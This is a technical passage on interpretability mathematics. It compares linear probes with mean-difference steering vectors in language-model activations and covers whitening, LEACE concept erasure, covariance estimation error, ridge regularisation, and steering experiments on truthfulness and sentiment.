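Before whitening, Δμ and w are 67 degrees apart, and each works poorly in the other's role. As a probe, Δμ separates the class means by 1.04 standard deviations of its score, while w separates them by 1.41. For a shift along w to raise the probe's score as much as adding Δμ does, it must have length 1.96. That shift is (0.38, 1.92), which is almost twice the real class difference in the second coordinate but only 8% of it in the first. The probe's score would therefore change by the full difference between the classes, even though the activation had moved to quite a different place from the other class.

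The cosine has a lower bound that depends only on the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance divided by the smallest. Let u = Σ^−½Δμ. Then w·Δμ = u·u, ‖Δμ‖² = uᵀΣu and ‖w‖² = uᵀΣ⁻¹u, so

cos(w, Δμ) = (u·u) / √[(uᵀΣu)(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)] ≥ 2√κ / (1 + κ).

The last step is Kantorovich's inequality. To prove it, let m and M be the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Every eigenvalue e satisfies (M − e)(e − m) ≥ 0, and dividing by e gives e + mM/e ≤ m + M. Averaging over the eigenvectors, weighted by their shares of the squared length of u, gives E[e] + mM·E[1/e] ≤ m + M. The left side is at least 2√(mM·E[e]E[1/e]), and rearranging gives the bound.

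The example attains the bound, since κ = 25 gives 10/26 = 0.38. This happens whenever u lies equally along the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest variance. A condition number of 10,000 allows a cosine as low as 0.02, but the cosine is 1 for any κ if Δμ is an eigenvector.

Measured cosines are well below 1. Using regularised discriminants, Sadeghi and Becker found values between 0.25 and 0.46 for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared 150 logistic probes with their activation patterns and found median cosines of 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The same bound holds for any probe and its pattern, so a cosine of 0.23 requires a condition number of at least 74.

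### Erasing a concept uses both directions

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, uses both the probe and the mean difference to make a concept undetectable to every linear classifier while changing the activations as little as possible. The paper proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the class means are equal, or equivalently, the activations have zero covariance with the labels. The method whitens the activations, removes the component that covaries with the labels, and reverses the whitening.

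For a concept with two values, this procedure reduces to

h → h − [w·(h − E[h]) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ, with w = Σ_h⁻¹Δμ.

LEACE uses the discriminant to measure how much of the concept to remove, and subtracts that amount along Δμ. An ordinary perpendicular projection that removes the component along Δμ would also make the class means equal, but it would change the activations more. In the two-dimensional example with equally large classes, the mean squared change is 30.6 for the perpendicular projection and 19.5 for LEACE.

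The LEACE solution is optimal for every inner product, so there is no need to choose one to measure the size of the edit. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that a common form of steering that removes a concept is a special case of LEACE when the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. In that case w and Δμ are parallel, and the perpendicular projection is already the best edit.

### Conditions for the coincidence

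The identity is exact if the probe is a Fisher or least-squares probe, the covariance is invertible, and the probe and mean difference are computed from the same data. But researchers often combine vectors from different sources, and whitening with the wrong covariance can push the two directions further apart. Whitening the vectors in the example with a covariance of diag(1, 25), perhaps from general web text, would change the mean difference to (5, 0.2) and the probe to (0.2, 5), and their cosine would fall from 0.38 to 0.08.

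For the same reason, the best probe for a given displacement can differ on every data set. Haufe and colleagues suggest that if a signal's pattern a stays the same while the noise changes, Σ⁻¹a, with Σ the covariance of the new data, gives a suitable probe without refitting on labels.

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ_W has no inverse, so researchers usually add a ridge term rI before inverting it. The resulting probe w satisfies (Σ_W + rI)w = Δμ. It therefore coincides with the mean difference after whitening with Σ_W + rI, but generally not after whitening with Σ_W alone.

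**Logistic probes** satisfy a different equation. Suppose the researcher minimises the average logistic loss plus a penalty (α/2)‖w‖², with no penalty on the constant term. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

π(1 − π)Δμ = Cov(h, p) + αw,

where p is the probability that the probe assigns to the concept. Without a penalty, the covariance of the activations with p points exactly along Δμ. The activation pattern uses the score w·h in place of p, so it will be close to Δμ if p rises roughly in a straight line with the score over most of the data.

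A very strong penalty makes p nearly constant, so Cov(h, p) almost vanishes and w itself points along Δμ. In the example, the probe and the mean difference would both be (5, 1) before whitening. Whitening would separate them, changing the probe to (25, 1) and the mean difference to (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.73.

When a hyperplane separates the training classes perfectly, a logistic probe approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks. That direction depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. For example, if one class is (0, 0) and (−2, −2) and the other is (2, 0) and (4, 2), the maximum-margin weights are (1, 0) and Δμ is (4, 2). Moving the last point to (4, 10) changes Δμ to (4, 6) but does not change the weights, so we should not expect a fixed rule based on Δμ and the covariance to recover them.

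Even so, Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine of 0.99 between the patterns of their penalised logistic probes and the mean differences. Each probe takes an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predicts whether copying it into a prompt for a direct answer will produce the correct answer. The patterns were also more stable than the weights when the researchers refitted each probe on five overlapping parts of the data. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

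The agreement between patterns and mean differences is a weaker test of the identity than 0.99 suggests. For any probe,

Σ_h w = π(1 − π)(w·Δμ)Δμ + Σ_W w,

and the first term always lies along Δμ. The second tends to emphasise high-variance directions, which often dominate Δμ as well. In the two-dimensional example with equally large classes, even the heavily penalised probe (5, 1) has the pattern (157.5, 7.5), whose cosine with Δμ is 0.99. A stricter comparison is the cosine after whitening,

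(w·Δμ) / √[(wᵀΣ_W w)(ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ)].

This equals the probe's separation divided by the best separation any linear probe could achieve. For the heavily penalised probe, it is 1.04/1.41 = 0.73.

With **unequal class covariances**, the identity still holds for the Fisher discriminant as long as Σ_W weights each class by its share of the data. But the discriminant may no longer be the best classifier, and logistic regression may give a different direction. Whitening with the covariance of only one class does not make the probe and steering vector coincide. If the two covariances in the example were diag(49, 1) and diag(1, 1), their average would still be diag(25, 1), but whitening with the first would give a cosine of 0.95 and whitening with the second would leave it at 0.38.

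With **correlated concepts**, the identity still holds, but the result is not what the researcher wants. Suppose that 75% of the female passages and 25% of the male ones are French. Let gender shift the activation by (1, 0) and language by (0, 1), with independent noise of variance 0.01 in each coordinate. The mean difference is then (1, 0.5), and its second coordinate comes entirely from language. The within-class covariance is diag(0.01, 0.1975), and the discriminant is proportional to (1, 0.025). The probe therefore barely depends on language, but multiplying it by the covariance gives (1, 0.5) again, up to scale. Steering with this pattern would push the text towards French as well as towards female words.

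Balancing the data removes this part of the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark did something similar when they trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and their negations. A feature that only detects that Paris and France belong together correlates with truth in the affirmative statements and with falsehood in the negated ones, so its contributions tend to cancel.

### The identity does not show that Δμ steers

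The Fisher discriminant w and the mean difference Δμ become identical after whitening because of how they are defined, whatever the labels mean. This would happen even if a researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin, so it is not evidence that the model uses the concept.

The effect of a displacement on the output depends on the later layers, which the covariance does not describe. Suppose that, in the two-dimensional example, the rest of the network responds only to the first coordinate. A step of length 1 then has an effect of 0.98 along Δμ and 0.20 along w. If the network responds only to the second coordinate, these effects are swapped. The activations, their covariance and both directions are the same in the two cases, so only an intervention on the model can distinguish the cases.

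### Which matrix compares what

Probes and displacements transform differently, so comparing two probes requires a different matrix than comparing two displacements. Below, Σ is the covariance of the activations and Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembeddings.

| Vectors to compare | Matrix | What the cosine measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two displacements of activations, such as mean differences | Σ⁻¹ | The angle between them after whitening |
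| Two probes | Σ | The correlation between their scores across texts |
| Two unembedding directions γ̄ | Cov(γ)⁻¹ | The angle under the causal inner product |
| Two displacements of final-layer embeddings | Cov(γ) | The correlation between the logit changes they cause across the vocabulary |
| A probe and a displacement | None for the dot product; Σ for the probe's length and Σ⁻¹ for the displacement's | The angle between them after whitening |

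A common mistake is to multiply Fisher weights by Σ^−½, as if they were a displacement. The weights already contain Σ⁻¹, so this corrects for the covariance twice. In the example, it would turn the probe (0.2, 1) into (0.04, 1), whose cosine with the whitened mean difference is 0.73 instead of the correct 1. Multiplying the weights by Σ⁻¹ to get a steering vector is worse, because the result, (0.008, 1), is 78 degrees from Δμ, while the unconverted weights are 67 degrees away.

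Unembedding directions are also probes, since γ̄ can be used to read a concept from the final-layer embedding. Two rows of the table apply to them, one using the activation covariance and the other using the inverse of the unembedding covariance. Changing coordinates leaves both cosines the same, but the activation covariance depends on which concepts occur together in texts, while the unembedding covariance depends on how concepts combine in the vocabulary. If French texts are disproportionately about men, the gender and language probes will have correlated scores even if the causal inner product makes them orthogonal.

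### Two ways to turn a probe into a steering vector

At the final layer, a researcher can compute either of two vectors from a probe w. The first is the probe's activation pattern, Σ_λ w, where Σ_λ is the covariance of the embeddings over a collection of texts. The second is Cov(γ)⁻¹w, obtained by substituting w for γ̄ in the formula λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄.

For the two vectors to be parallel for every w, there must be a number c(w) such that

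Cov(γ)Σ_λ w = c(w)w.

Every vector is then an eigenvector of Cov(γ)Σ_λ. Applying the equation to the sum of two independent vectors w₁ and w₂ gives c(w₁ + w₂)(w₁ + w₂) = c(w₁)w₁ + c(w₂)w₂, so all three numbers must be equal. The product is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, and

Σ_λ = c·Cov(γ)⁻¹.

In other words, embeddings would have to vary most in the directions where the unembeddings vary least, and in exactly inverse proportion.

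The two methods can agree on single concepts under a weaker condition. In the earlier four-token model, the gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1), while the corresponding embedding directions are (1, −1) and (0, 1). Write each context vector as f(1, −1) + t(0, 1), where f measures how strongly the context favours female words and t how strongly it favours French ones. The gender probe's score is f, so its activation pattern points along

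Cov(λ, f) = Var(f)(1, −1) + Cov(f, t)(0, 1).

If f and t are uncorrelated across the texts, this is the direction (1, −1), which Cov(γ)⁻¹ also gives. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the pattern is (1, −0.5). Adding this pattern would raise the log-odds of French words half as much as those of female words, while adding (1, −1) would leave the odds of French words unchanged.

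The two methods can disagree on a probe that mixes concepts even when f and t are uncorrelated. For the direction from "king" to "reine", (2, 1), the inverse covariance gives (1, 0). If t is uncorrelated with f but has four times its variance, the activation pattern is (1, 3), which is 72 degrees from (1, 0). In this model the methods agree for every probe only if f and t are uncorrelated and have equal variances. More generally, for the methods to agree, a concept that varies widely among the words of the vocabulary would have to vary little among contexts.

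The two methods cannot agree exactly for every collection of texts. Replacing news articles with bilingual dialogue would change Σ_λ but not Cov(γ), which comes from the fixed output layer. They could still agree approximately, and one could test this by computing the eigenvalues of Cov(γ)Σ_λ. The closer the eigenvalues are to one another, the more nearly the methods agree. These eigenvalues do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

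No one seems to have published measurements of these eigenvalues for a language model. The nearest evidence comes from Acharya and colleagues, who found that differences between final-layer activations tend to lie towards the low-variance end of the spectrum. This loosely fits the inverse relation, but they measured a few concept differences, not the covariance of embeddings over ordinary text. A researcher therefore cannot assume that Σ_λ w and Cov(γ)⁻¹w give the same steering vector, and still has to choose between them.

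## How well can a high-dimensional covariance be estimated and inverted?

Both the causal inner product and the Fisher discriminant require inverting a covariance matrix with millions of entries, and so far we have assumed that we know this matrix exactly. We know it almost exactly for the unembeddings, because the output layer lists every token. Anyone with the weights can compute the covariance of LLaMA-2's 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions without sampling error, though it is harder to decide which tokens to include and how to weight them. The activation covariance depends on all the texts a model might read, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample, often with fewer texts than the activations have dimensions.

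### Small eigenvalues

The directions with the least variance get the largest weights in the inverse of a covariance, and the same estimation error changes the inverse most in those directions. Suppose a covariance has eigenvalues 25 and 1, and we underestimate each by 0.5. The inverse rises by about 2% along the first eigenvector and doubles along the second. In general, a small error δ in an eigenvalue e changes 1/e by about δ/e².

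The condition number of a matrix measures how much inverting it can magnify relative errors. For the unembeddings of 17 models, Acharya and colleagues list values from 2,600 in Qwen3-0.6B to 284,000 in Mistral-7B. At 284,000, the relative rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, can grow to about 2%. The 16-bit formats in which many models store their weights are far too imprecise for the inversion.

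Sampling also spreads the estimated eigenvalues apart. Suppose the true variance is 1 in each of d = 4,096 directions. With n = 10,000 Gaussian examples, the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance range from about 0.13 to 2.69, because the Marchenko–Pastur law puts their limits at (1 ± √(d/n))². Their inverses range from 0.37 to 7.7. Whitening with this estimate would stretch some directions far more than others, even though the true variances are equal.

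### Which tokens count?

Park and colleagues subtract the average unembedding m before computing the covariance of the unembeddings γ. Acharya and colleagues do not subtract it by default. They use the average of γγᵀ, which equals Cov(γ) + mmᵀ. The softmax does not determine m, so the mmᵀ term is arbitrary.

In the four-token model with unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the centred covariance makes gender and language orthogonal, while the uncentred matrix gives them a cosine of −0.5. Subtracting (0.5, 0.5) from all four vectors changes the uncentred cosine to 0 without changing any probability.

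Weighting tokens by frequency has a different drawback, because it concentrates the weight on relatively few tokens. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k. For a vocabulary of 32,000, this makes 1/Σpᵢ² only 73, where pᵢ is the frequency of token i. The weights are as concentrated as equal weights on 73 tokens, so most of the 4,096 eigenvalues depend on tokens with very little weight.

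Uniform weighting has the opposite problem, since tokens that almost never occurred in training count in full. Their effect depends on where their vectors lie. If they make up a share p of the vocabulary and still have random initial values, with variance s² in every direction and the same mean as the rest, the covariance is

(1 − p)C + ps²I,

where C is the covariance of the other tokens. Untrained tokens would then act as a ridge term of ps²/(1 − p) that the researcher never chose. If they all lie near one point instead, they add variance along the line from that point to the mean of the other tokens, and whitening shrinks that direction. No one seems to have removed such tokens and recomputed the angles between concepts.

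Acharya and colleagues constructed the covariance in eight ways. For each, they computed the mean Gini deviation of their activation differences. This value is negative when the differences lie mainly in low-variance directions. The language subset contains only tokens from the languages under study.

| Tokens and weighting | Centred | Mean Gini deviation | Models with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
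| Language subset | No | −0.275 | 17 of 17 |
| Language subset | Yes | −0.288 | 17 of 17 |
| Language subset, weighted by frequency | No | −0.350 | 17 of 17 |
| Language subset, weighted by frequency | Yes | −0.367 | 17 of 17 |
| Full vocabulary | No | −0.274 | 17 of 17 |
| Full vocabulary | Yes | −0.271 | 16 of 17 |
| Input embeddings | No | −0.271 | 17 of 17 |
| Input embeddings | Yes | −0.269 | 17 of 17 |

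Frequency weighting made the largest difference and strengthened the effect, which Acharya and colleagues take as evidence that rare tokens did not produce it. But the table covers only one spectral statistic, the Gini deviation, and no angles between concepts. The statistic also seems insensitive to the choice of matrix, since it barely changes when the covariance comes from the input embeddings, which are separate weights in some of these models. Two covariances could have the same Gini deviation and give quite different cosines, so the table does not show that the causal inner product is robust to these choices.

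### Sampling error in the activation covariance

Suppose we know Δμ exactly but have to estimate Σ from n Gaussian examples. Radar engineers face the same problem when they look for a known signal v in noise of unknown covariance. Their optimal filter is Σ⁻¹v, which is the Fisher discriminant with v in place of Δμ. *A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis* (Besson, 2021) derives the exact loss from estimating Σ. It uses complex-valued data, but the same argument works for real data.

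We can whiten the examples with the true Σ, so that their coordinates are independent with variance 1, and rotate them so that Δμ lies along the first axis. The true probe then lies along this axis too. Let W be the sum of hhᵀ over the n examples, where each h is measured from its known mean. The estimated probe is proportional to the first column of W⁻¹. The block matrix inversion formula shows that this column is proportional to (1, −t), where t contains the d − 1 coefficients of a least-squares regression of the first coordinate on the others.

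The true coefficients are zero because the coordinates are independent, but the fitted ones pick up noise. The squared cosine between the estimated and true probes is therefore 1/(1 + ‖t‖²). The expected value of ‖t‖² is (d − 1)/(n − d), so for large d

cos ≈ 1/√(1 + d/(n − d)) = √(1 − d/n).

The squared cosine has a beta distribution with mean (n − d + 2)/(n + 1). This distribution does not depend on the covariance Σ, so the loss is the same whether Σ is well or badly conditioned.

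With 4,096 dimensions, 10,000 examples give a cosine of 0.77 (an angle of 40 degrees), and 100,000 give 0.98 (12 degrees). The cosine is also the fraction of the best possible separation that the estimated probe achieves on new texts. A rule of thumb in radar, which Besson derives from the mean, is that the squared cosine averages one half when n = 2d − 3, or 8,189 examples here.

The errors do not systematically change the probe's direction. *Discriminant analysis in small and large dimensions* (2017) shows that the estimated coefficients are on average 1/(1 − c) times the true ones, where c is the limit of d/n. This implies that with 10,000 examples, every coefficient is on average about 1.7 times its true value, so averaging the estimates from many independent samples would recover the right direction.

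Other calculations with the same covariance are less sensitive to estimation error. To turn a known probe w into its activation pattern, we multiply by the estimated covariance instead of its inverse. The resulting pattern has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + d/n) with the true pattern in whitened coordinates. Comparing two known displacements uses the inverse, but the estimated whitened cosine is as precise as a correlation computed from n − d + 2 pairs of numbers. For two orthogonal displacements, its standard error is about 1/√(n − d + 2).

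| Examples, with d = 4,096 | Cosine of estimated and true probe | Cosine of estimated and true pattern | Standard error of a whitened cosine near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No inverse | 0.44 | No inverse |
| 5,000 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.013 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.003 |

So if two mean differences are accurate, a sample can be large enough to compare them but too small to give a reliable probe.

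The probe formula also roughly estimates how much the causal inner product depends on a particular tokenizer. If we treat LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens as a random sample of possible tokens, the cosine for a known word direction is 0.93. For Gemma-2B, with about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, it is above 0.99.

### Errors outside the formula

In practice researchers also have to estimate Δμ. With two equally large classes and n examples in total, the error in the whitened mean difference has an expected squared length of 4d/n. If J = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ is the squared separation of the classes, the cosine for the probe falls to about

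√[(1 − d/n) / (1 + 4d/(nJ))].

For classes two standard deviations apart, J = 4, and 10,000 examples give 0.65 instead of 0.77.

Noise in the means also makes related concepts look closer to orthogonal. Suppose two concepts have a true whitened cosine of 0.5 and each has J = 4, and a researcher estimates each mean difference from a separate set of 10,000 texts. The noise lengthens both vectors but on average leaves their inner product unchanged, so the estimated cosine is about 0.35. A near-zero cosine between concepts with few examples is therefore weak evidence that they are unrelated.

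The loss can be much larger if the covariance comes from texts that vary in the concept. Besson analyses this case for a radar signal present in the training data. The same formula applies approximately when Δμ comes from one source and the covariance from general text in which half the passages have the concept. With classes four standard deviations apart and 10,000 examples, the cosine drops from 0.77 to 0.47. Computing the mean difference and the covariance from the same labelled texts avoids this extra loss, because the total and within-class covariances, if invertible, then give the same probe.

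Besson also finds a loss when the data to be filtered contain interference that was absent from the training sample, and the loss grows with the strength of the interference. A probe whose covariance was estimated only from short reviews could fail in this way on computer code. The number of examples can also overstate the information in a sample, because neighbouring tokens in a document have related activations. For example, 10,000 tokens from 100 documents contain less information than 10,000 independent texts.

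Cheng, Chen and Song (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Beamforming Under Finite Training*, define the loss as one minus the squared cosine. They prove that, to first order, no estimator, biased or unbiased, can guarantee an average loss below (d − 1)/n for all covariances close to the true one. Plain inversion achieves this bound. Their proof assumes complex Gaussian data and a fixed dimension, so it is only a guide when n is two or three times d.

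The limit is lower if the researcher can assume something about Σ. For a row of evenly spaced sensors with interference from K separate sources, Cheng and colleagues show that the loss can be K/n or less. Every remedy for language models also depends on an assumption about Σ, and the result is biased to the extent that the assumption is wrong.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

With 1,000 labelled texts, the within-class covariance has a rank of at most 998. In 4,096 dimensions, it has zero variance in at least 3,098 independent directions, so it has no inverse. Girard (2009), in *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis*, proved that standard discriminant methods perform poorly when the dimension exceeds the sample size. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) proves that a family of directions estimated from labelled data does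 not converge to the true directions when the dimension grows and the sample size stays fixed, although a large mean difference reduces the error.

Software will still return an answer if the researcher uses a pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the non-zero eigenvalues. For example, suppose that Σ_W = diag(25, 1, 0) and Δμ = (5, 1, 1), so the last coordinate happens not to vary within either class in the sample. The pseudo-inverse gives the probe (0.2, 1, 0), which ignores the last coordinate even though it is the only one that separates the sample perfectly.

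Adding a tiny ridge term instead gives almost exactly (0, 0, 1). Sadeghi and Becker derive the general rule that, as the ridge shrinks to zero, the probe approaches the part of Δμ outside the span of the within-class deviations. This limiting direction gives every training text in a class the same score, but new texts will generally vary along it, so perfect separation of the training set is weak evidence that the probe will separate new texts.

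The pseudo-inverse of the total covariance also gives (0, 0, 1). To see why, write b for the part of Δμ outside the span. Since Σ_W b = 0 and Δμ·b = ‖b‖²,

[Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ] b = π(1 − π)‖b‖²Δμ,

so b solves the equation for the probe up to scale. When examples are scarce, the pseudo-inverses of the within-class and total covariances therefore give perpendicular probes.

### Ridge terms and shrinkage

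The most common remedy is to add a ridge term λI before inverting:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

w_λ can be computed by finding the eigenvectors of Σ, dividing the component of Δμ along each by e + λ, where e is its eigenvalue, and summing the results. Adding λ has little effect on the weights of components with e much larger than λ, while those with e much smaller than λ all get nearly the same weight. The direction of w_λ approaches that of Δμ as λ grows, and if Σ is invertible, w_λ approaches the Fisher discriminant as λ shrinks to zero.

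For the earlier example with Σ = diag(25, 1) and Δμ = (5, 1), the mean variance is 13.

| Ridge λ | Direction of w_λ | Cosine with Δμ | Share of the best possible separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 1) | 0.38 | 100% |
| 1 | (0.38, 1) | 0.54 | 95% |
| 13 | (1.84, 1) | 0.96 | 78% |
| Very large | (5, 1) | 1.00 | 73% |

A ridge equal to the mean variance raises the cosine between the probe and the mean difference from 0.38 to 0.96, so the result depends partly on the regulariser. If a researcher used this ridge and reported that the two directions nearly coincide, the agreement would be mostly due to the ridge.

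A ridge also brings back the dependence on coordinates that inverse covariances were meant to remove. For example, dividing the first coordinate by 5 turns a covariance of diag(25, 1) into the identity matrix and Δμ = (5, 1) into (1, 1). After this rescaling, adding a ridge doesn't change the probe's direction, which is (0.2, 1) in the original coordinates. The same λ therefore gives different probes for two versions of a model that make identical predictions.

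The effect of the ridge λ depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because τ is about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A ridge of 0.1 would be ten times the average variance in LLaMA and negligible in Gemma. The fixed ridge of 0.1 that Acharya and colleagues used may have whitened some models more strongly than others.

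Setting the ridge in units of the mean variance can fail when a few coordinates take extreme values, which Elhage and colleagues found in residual streams. Suppose that one of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 1,000,000 and the others range from 0.1 to 10, with an average of 1. The mean variance is then 245. With a ridge of that size, coordinates with variances of 0.1 and 10 get weights that differ by only 4%.

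As Sadeghi and Becker point out, adding a ridge is equivalent to shrinking Σ towards a covariance with equal variance in all directions, since Σ + λI is proportional to

(1 − s)Σ + sτI, with s = λ/(λ + τ).

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage chooses s from the data. It estimates the sampling error of the covariance from how much hhᵀ varies between centred examples, then divides this error by the squared distance between the estimated covariance and τI. The ratio, capped at 1, is used as s. The method aims to minimise the expected squared error in the entries of Σ, which is not the same as minimising the error in its inverse or in the angles.

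To see the bias, suppose that half of 4,096 coordinates have variance 25 and half have variance 1, with Δμ five times as large in the high-variance half. The cosine between the true probe and Δμ is again 0.38. With 10,000 Gaussian examples, the method gives s ≈ 0.32, equivalent to a ridge of about 6.3. Applying that much shrinkage to the true covariance raises the cosine to 0.87. With 100,000 examples, the ridge falls to about 0.6 and the cosine to 0.48. Two researchers applying the same algorithm to the same model and concept could therefore reach different conclusions only because one had more text.

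### Truncation and diagonal whitening

Truncation inverts the covariance on the k eigenvectors with the largest variance and discards the rest. This avoids the unstable small eigenvalues, but it assumes that the discarded directions contain nothing important. In the two-dimensional example, keeping one eigenvector gives the probe (0.2, 0), which achieves 71% of the best separation, less than Δμ does.

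Acharya and colleagues give a reason to expect such losses. Using the same eigenvector ranking as for the Gini deviation, they measured the share of total variance needed to reach half of a concept vector's squared length. This share averaged 93% for activation differences and 76% for random directions. For activation differences, it exceeded 95% in 10 of the 17 models, where a cutoff that kept 95% of the variance would discard more than half of a typical concept vector's squared length. These figures use the unembedding spectrum, and truncating an activation covariance could have a different effect.

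Diagonal whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and ignores correlations. It needs only d variances, so it works even when n is smaller than d. For Gaussian data, each variance estimate has a relative standard error of about √(2/n), or 1.4% with 10,000 examples. But diagonal whitening corrects only for differences in variance between the coordinate axes, and rotating the activations would change those differences.

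In the earlier four-token model, the covariance has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The gender direction (1, 0) and language direction (1, 1) have a Euclidean cosine of 0.71. Diagonal whitening reduces the cosine only to 0.58, while full whitening reduces it to 0, because most of the overlap comes from the correlation between the coordinates.

### What to report

Splitting the data in half gives a direct check on sampling error. The researcher estimates a probe from each half and computes the correlation r between their scores on new texts, within each class. This correlation is the cosine between the probes under the true covariance, and measuring it does not require another matrix inversion. If Δμ is known exactly and each half has more examples than dimensions, then on average r ≈ 1 − 2d/n. The probe from the full sample has a cosine with the true probe of about

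√(1 − d/n) = √[(1 + r)/2].

With 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 examples, probes fitted on the two halves would correlate at only 0.18, while the full sample would give 0.77. If both halves use the same estimated Δμ, they share its error, so the check overstates the probe's stability. With a ridge, high agreement can also mean that both probes are close to Δμ, so stability alone does not show that the whitening is accurate.

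A study that reports whitened angles should include enough detail for readers to judge these effects:

- The number of independent texts in each class, the number of dimensions, and whether the mean difference and covariance come from the same texts. For unembeddings, the corresponding details are the token set, the weighting and the centring.
- The ridge λ as a multiple of the mean variance, how the researcher chose it, and the main angles at ridges ten times smaller and ten times larger. With truncation, the number of components plays the same role.
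- The eigenvalues of the covariance before and after regularisation, since a condition number alone does not show whether the small eigenvalues are a handful of outliers or half the spectrum.
- The angles from each half of the data, with a new mean difference for each half. For the causal inner product, one can split the vocabulary at random and compute the covariance from each half, keeping the word pairs fixed.

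## Do the directions that probe best also steer best?

In ordinary coordinates, a covariance-adjusted probe for truthfulness or sentiment is typically more than 60 degrees from the mean difference, so the two are unlikely to steer equally well. The mean difference steered better in experiments from 2023, but the interventions along the two directions were not equally strong.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. They scored its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by multiplying a score for truth by a score for informativeness. The product was 30.5% without steering, 34.8% when they shifted along the weights of trained probes and 42.3% along the mean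 differences.

They tuned the strength separately for each kind of direction. On ordinary web text, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering was 0.27 for the mean differences and 0.06 for the probe weights. For small pushes, this divergence grows with the square of the strength. If the gain in truthfulness is proportional to the strength, reducing the mean-difference push to a divergence of 0.06 would have given a gain of about 5.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe weights.

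Marks and Tegmark shifted activations in LLaMA-2 to make it label false translations as true, and true ones as false. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labels the shifted statements as confidently as real examples of the other kind. In the 13-billion-parameter model, shifting along the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements about cities scored 0.77 for false-to-true and 0.90 for true-to-false, while shifting along a logistic probe's direction scored 0.13 and 0.19.

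They set the length of each shift so that the probe's own score rose by the gap between the average false and the average true statement. For the mean difference, this shift is Δμ. For a logistic probe w it is

[(w·Δμ)/(w·w)] w,

whose length is that of Δμ times the cosine between the two. If only the part of a shift along Δμ affects the output, the probe's effect is therefore cos² times that of Δμ. A cosine of about 0.45 would be enough to explain the whole gap. In the 70-billion-parameter model, where there was much less of a gap to explain, the scores were 0.58 and 0.89 for the mean difference and 0.55 and 0.99 for the probe.

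Sadeghi and Becker also cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, as evidence that the two kinds of direction can detect a concept equally well but have different effects when used to steer.

### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

These experiments compared two fixed directions, while Sadeghi and Becker compared directions across the ridge family w_λ from the previous section, which runs from the covariance-adjusted probe at small λ to the mean difference Δμ at large λ. They tested 13 values of λ from τ/1000 to 1000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension, and also tested Δμ itself. They used LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at one layer slightly before the middle of the network.

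For truthfulness, the probe had to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probe had to distinguish positive from negative Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after "Overall, the experience was". The researchers estimated the directions on half of the questions or reviews and tested them on the other half.

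They measured probing performance by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. To steer, they scaled each direction to length 1 and added it to the activation at six strengths. They measured the KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences at each strength and compared all directions at the same small divergence, so that a direction could not appear to steer better simply by disturbing the model more on neutral text.

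The table gives the best ridges in units of τ. A range includes every ridge within one standard error of the best.

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Best ridge for probing | Best ridge for steering | Effect at λ = τ relative to Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 |
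| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 3 | 32 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 3 | 32 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 |

In all six cases, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that probed best. The mean difference itself was a worse probe, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89. The order of the best ridges for probing and steering did not depend much on the permitted side effect. With the permitted divergence set between a quarter and four times its original value, the best ridge for steering was still at least 3τ.

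How well a probe steers compared with the mean difference depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction in the family steered clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (99–111% of its effect). An intermediate direction, chosen on one part of the held-out reviews, steered 27–56% better than the mean difference on the other part.

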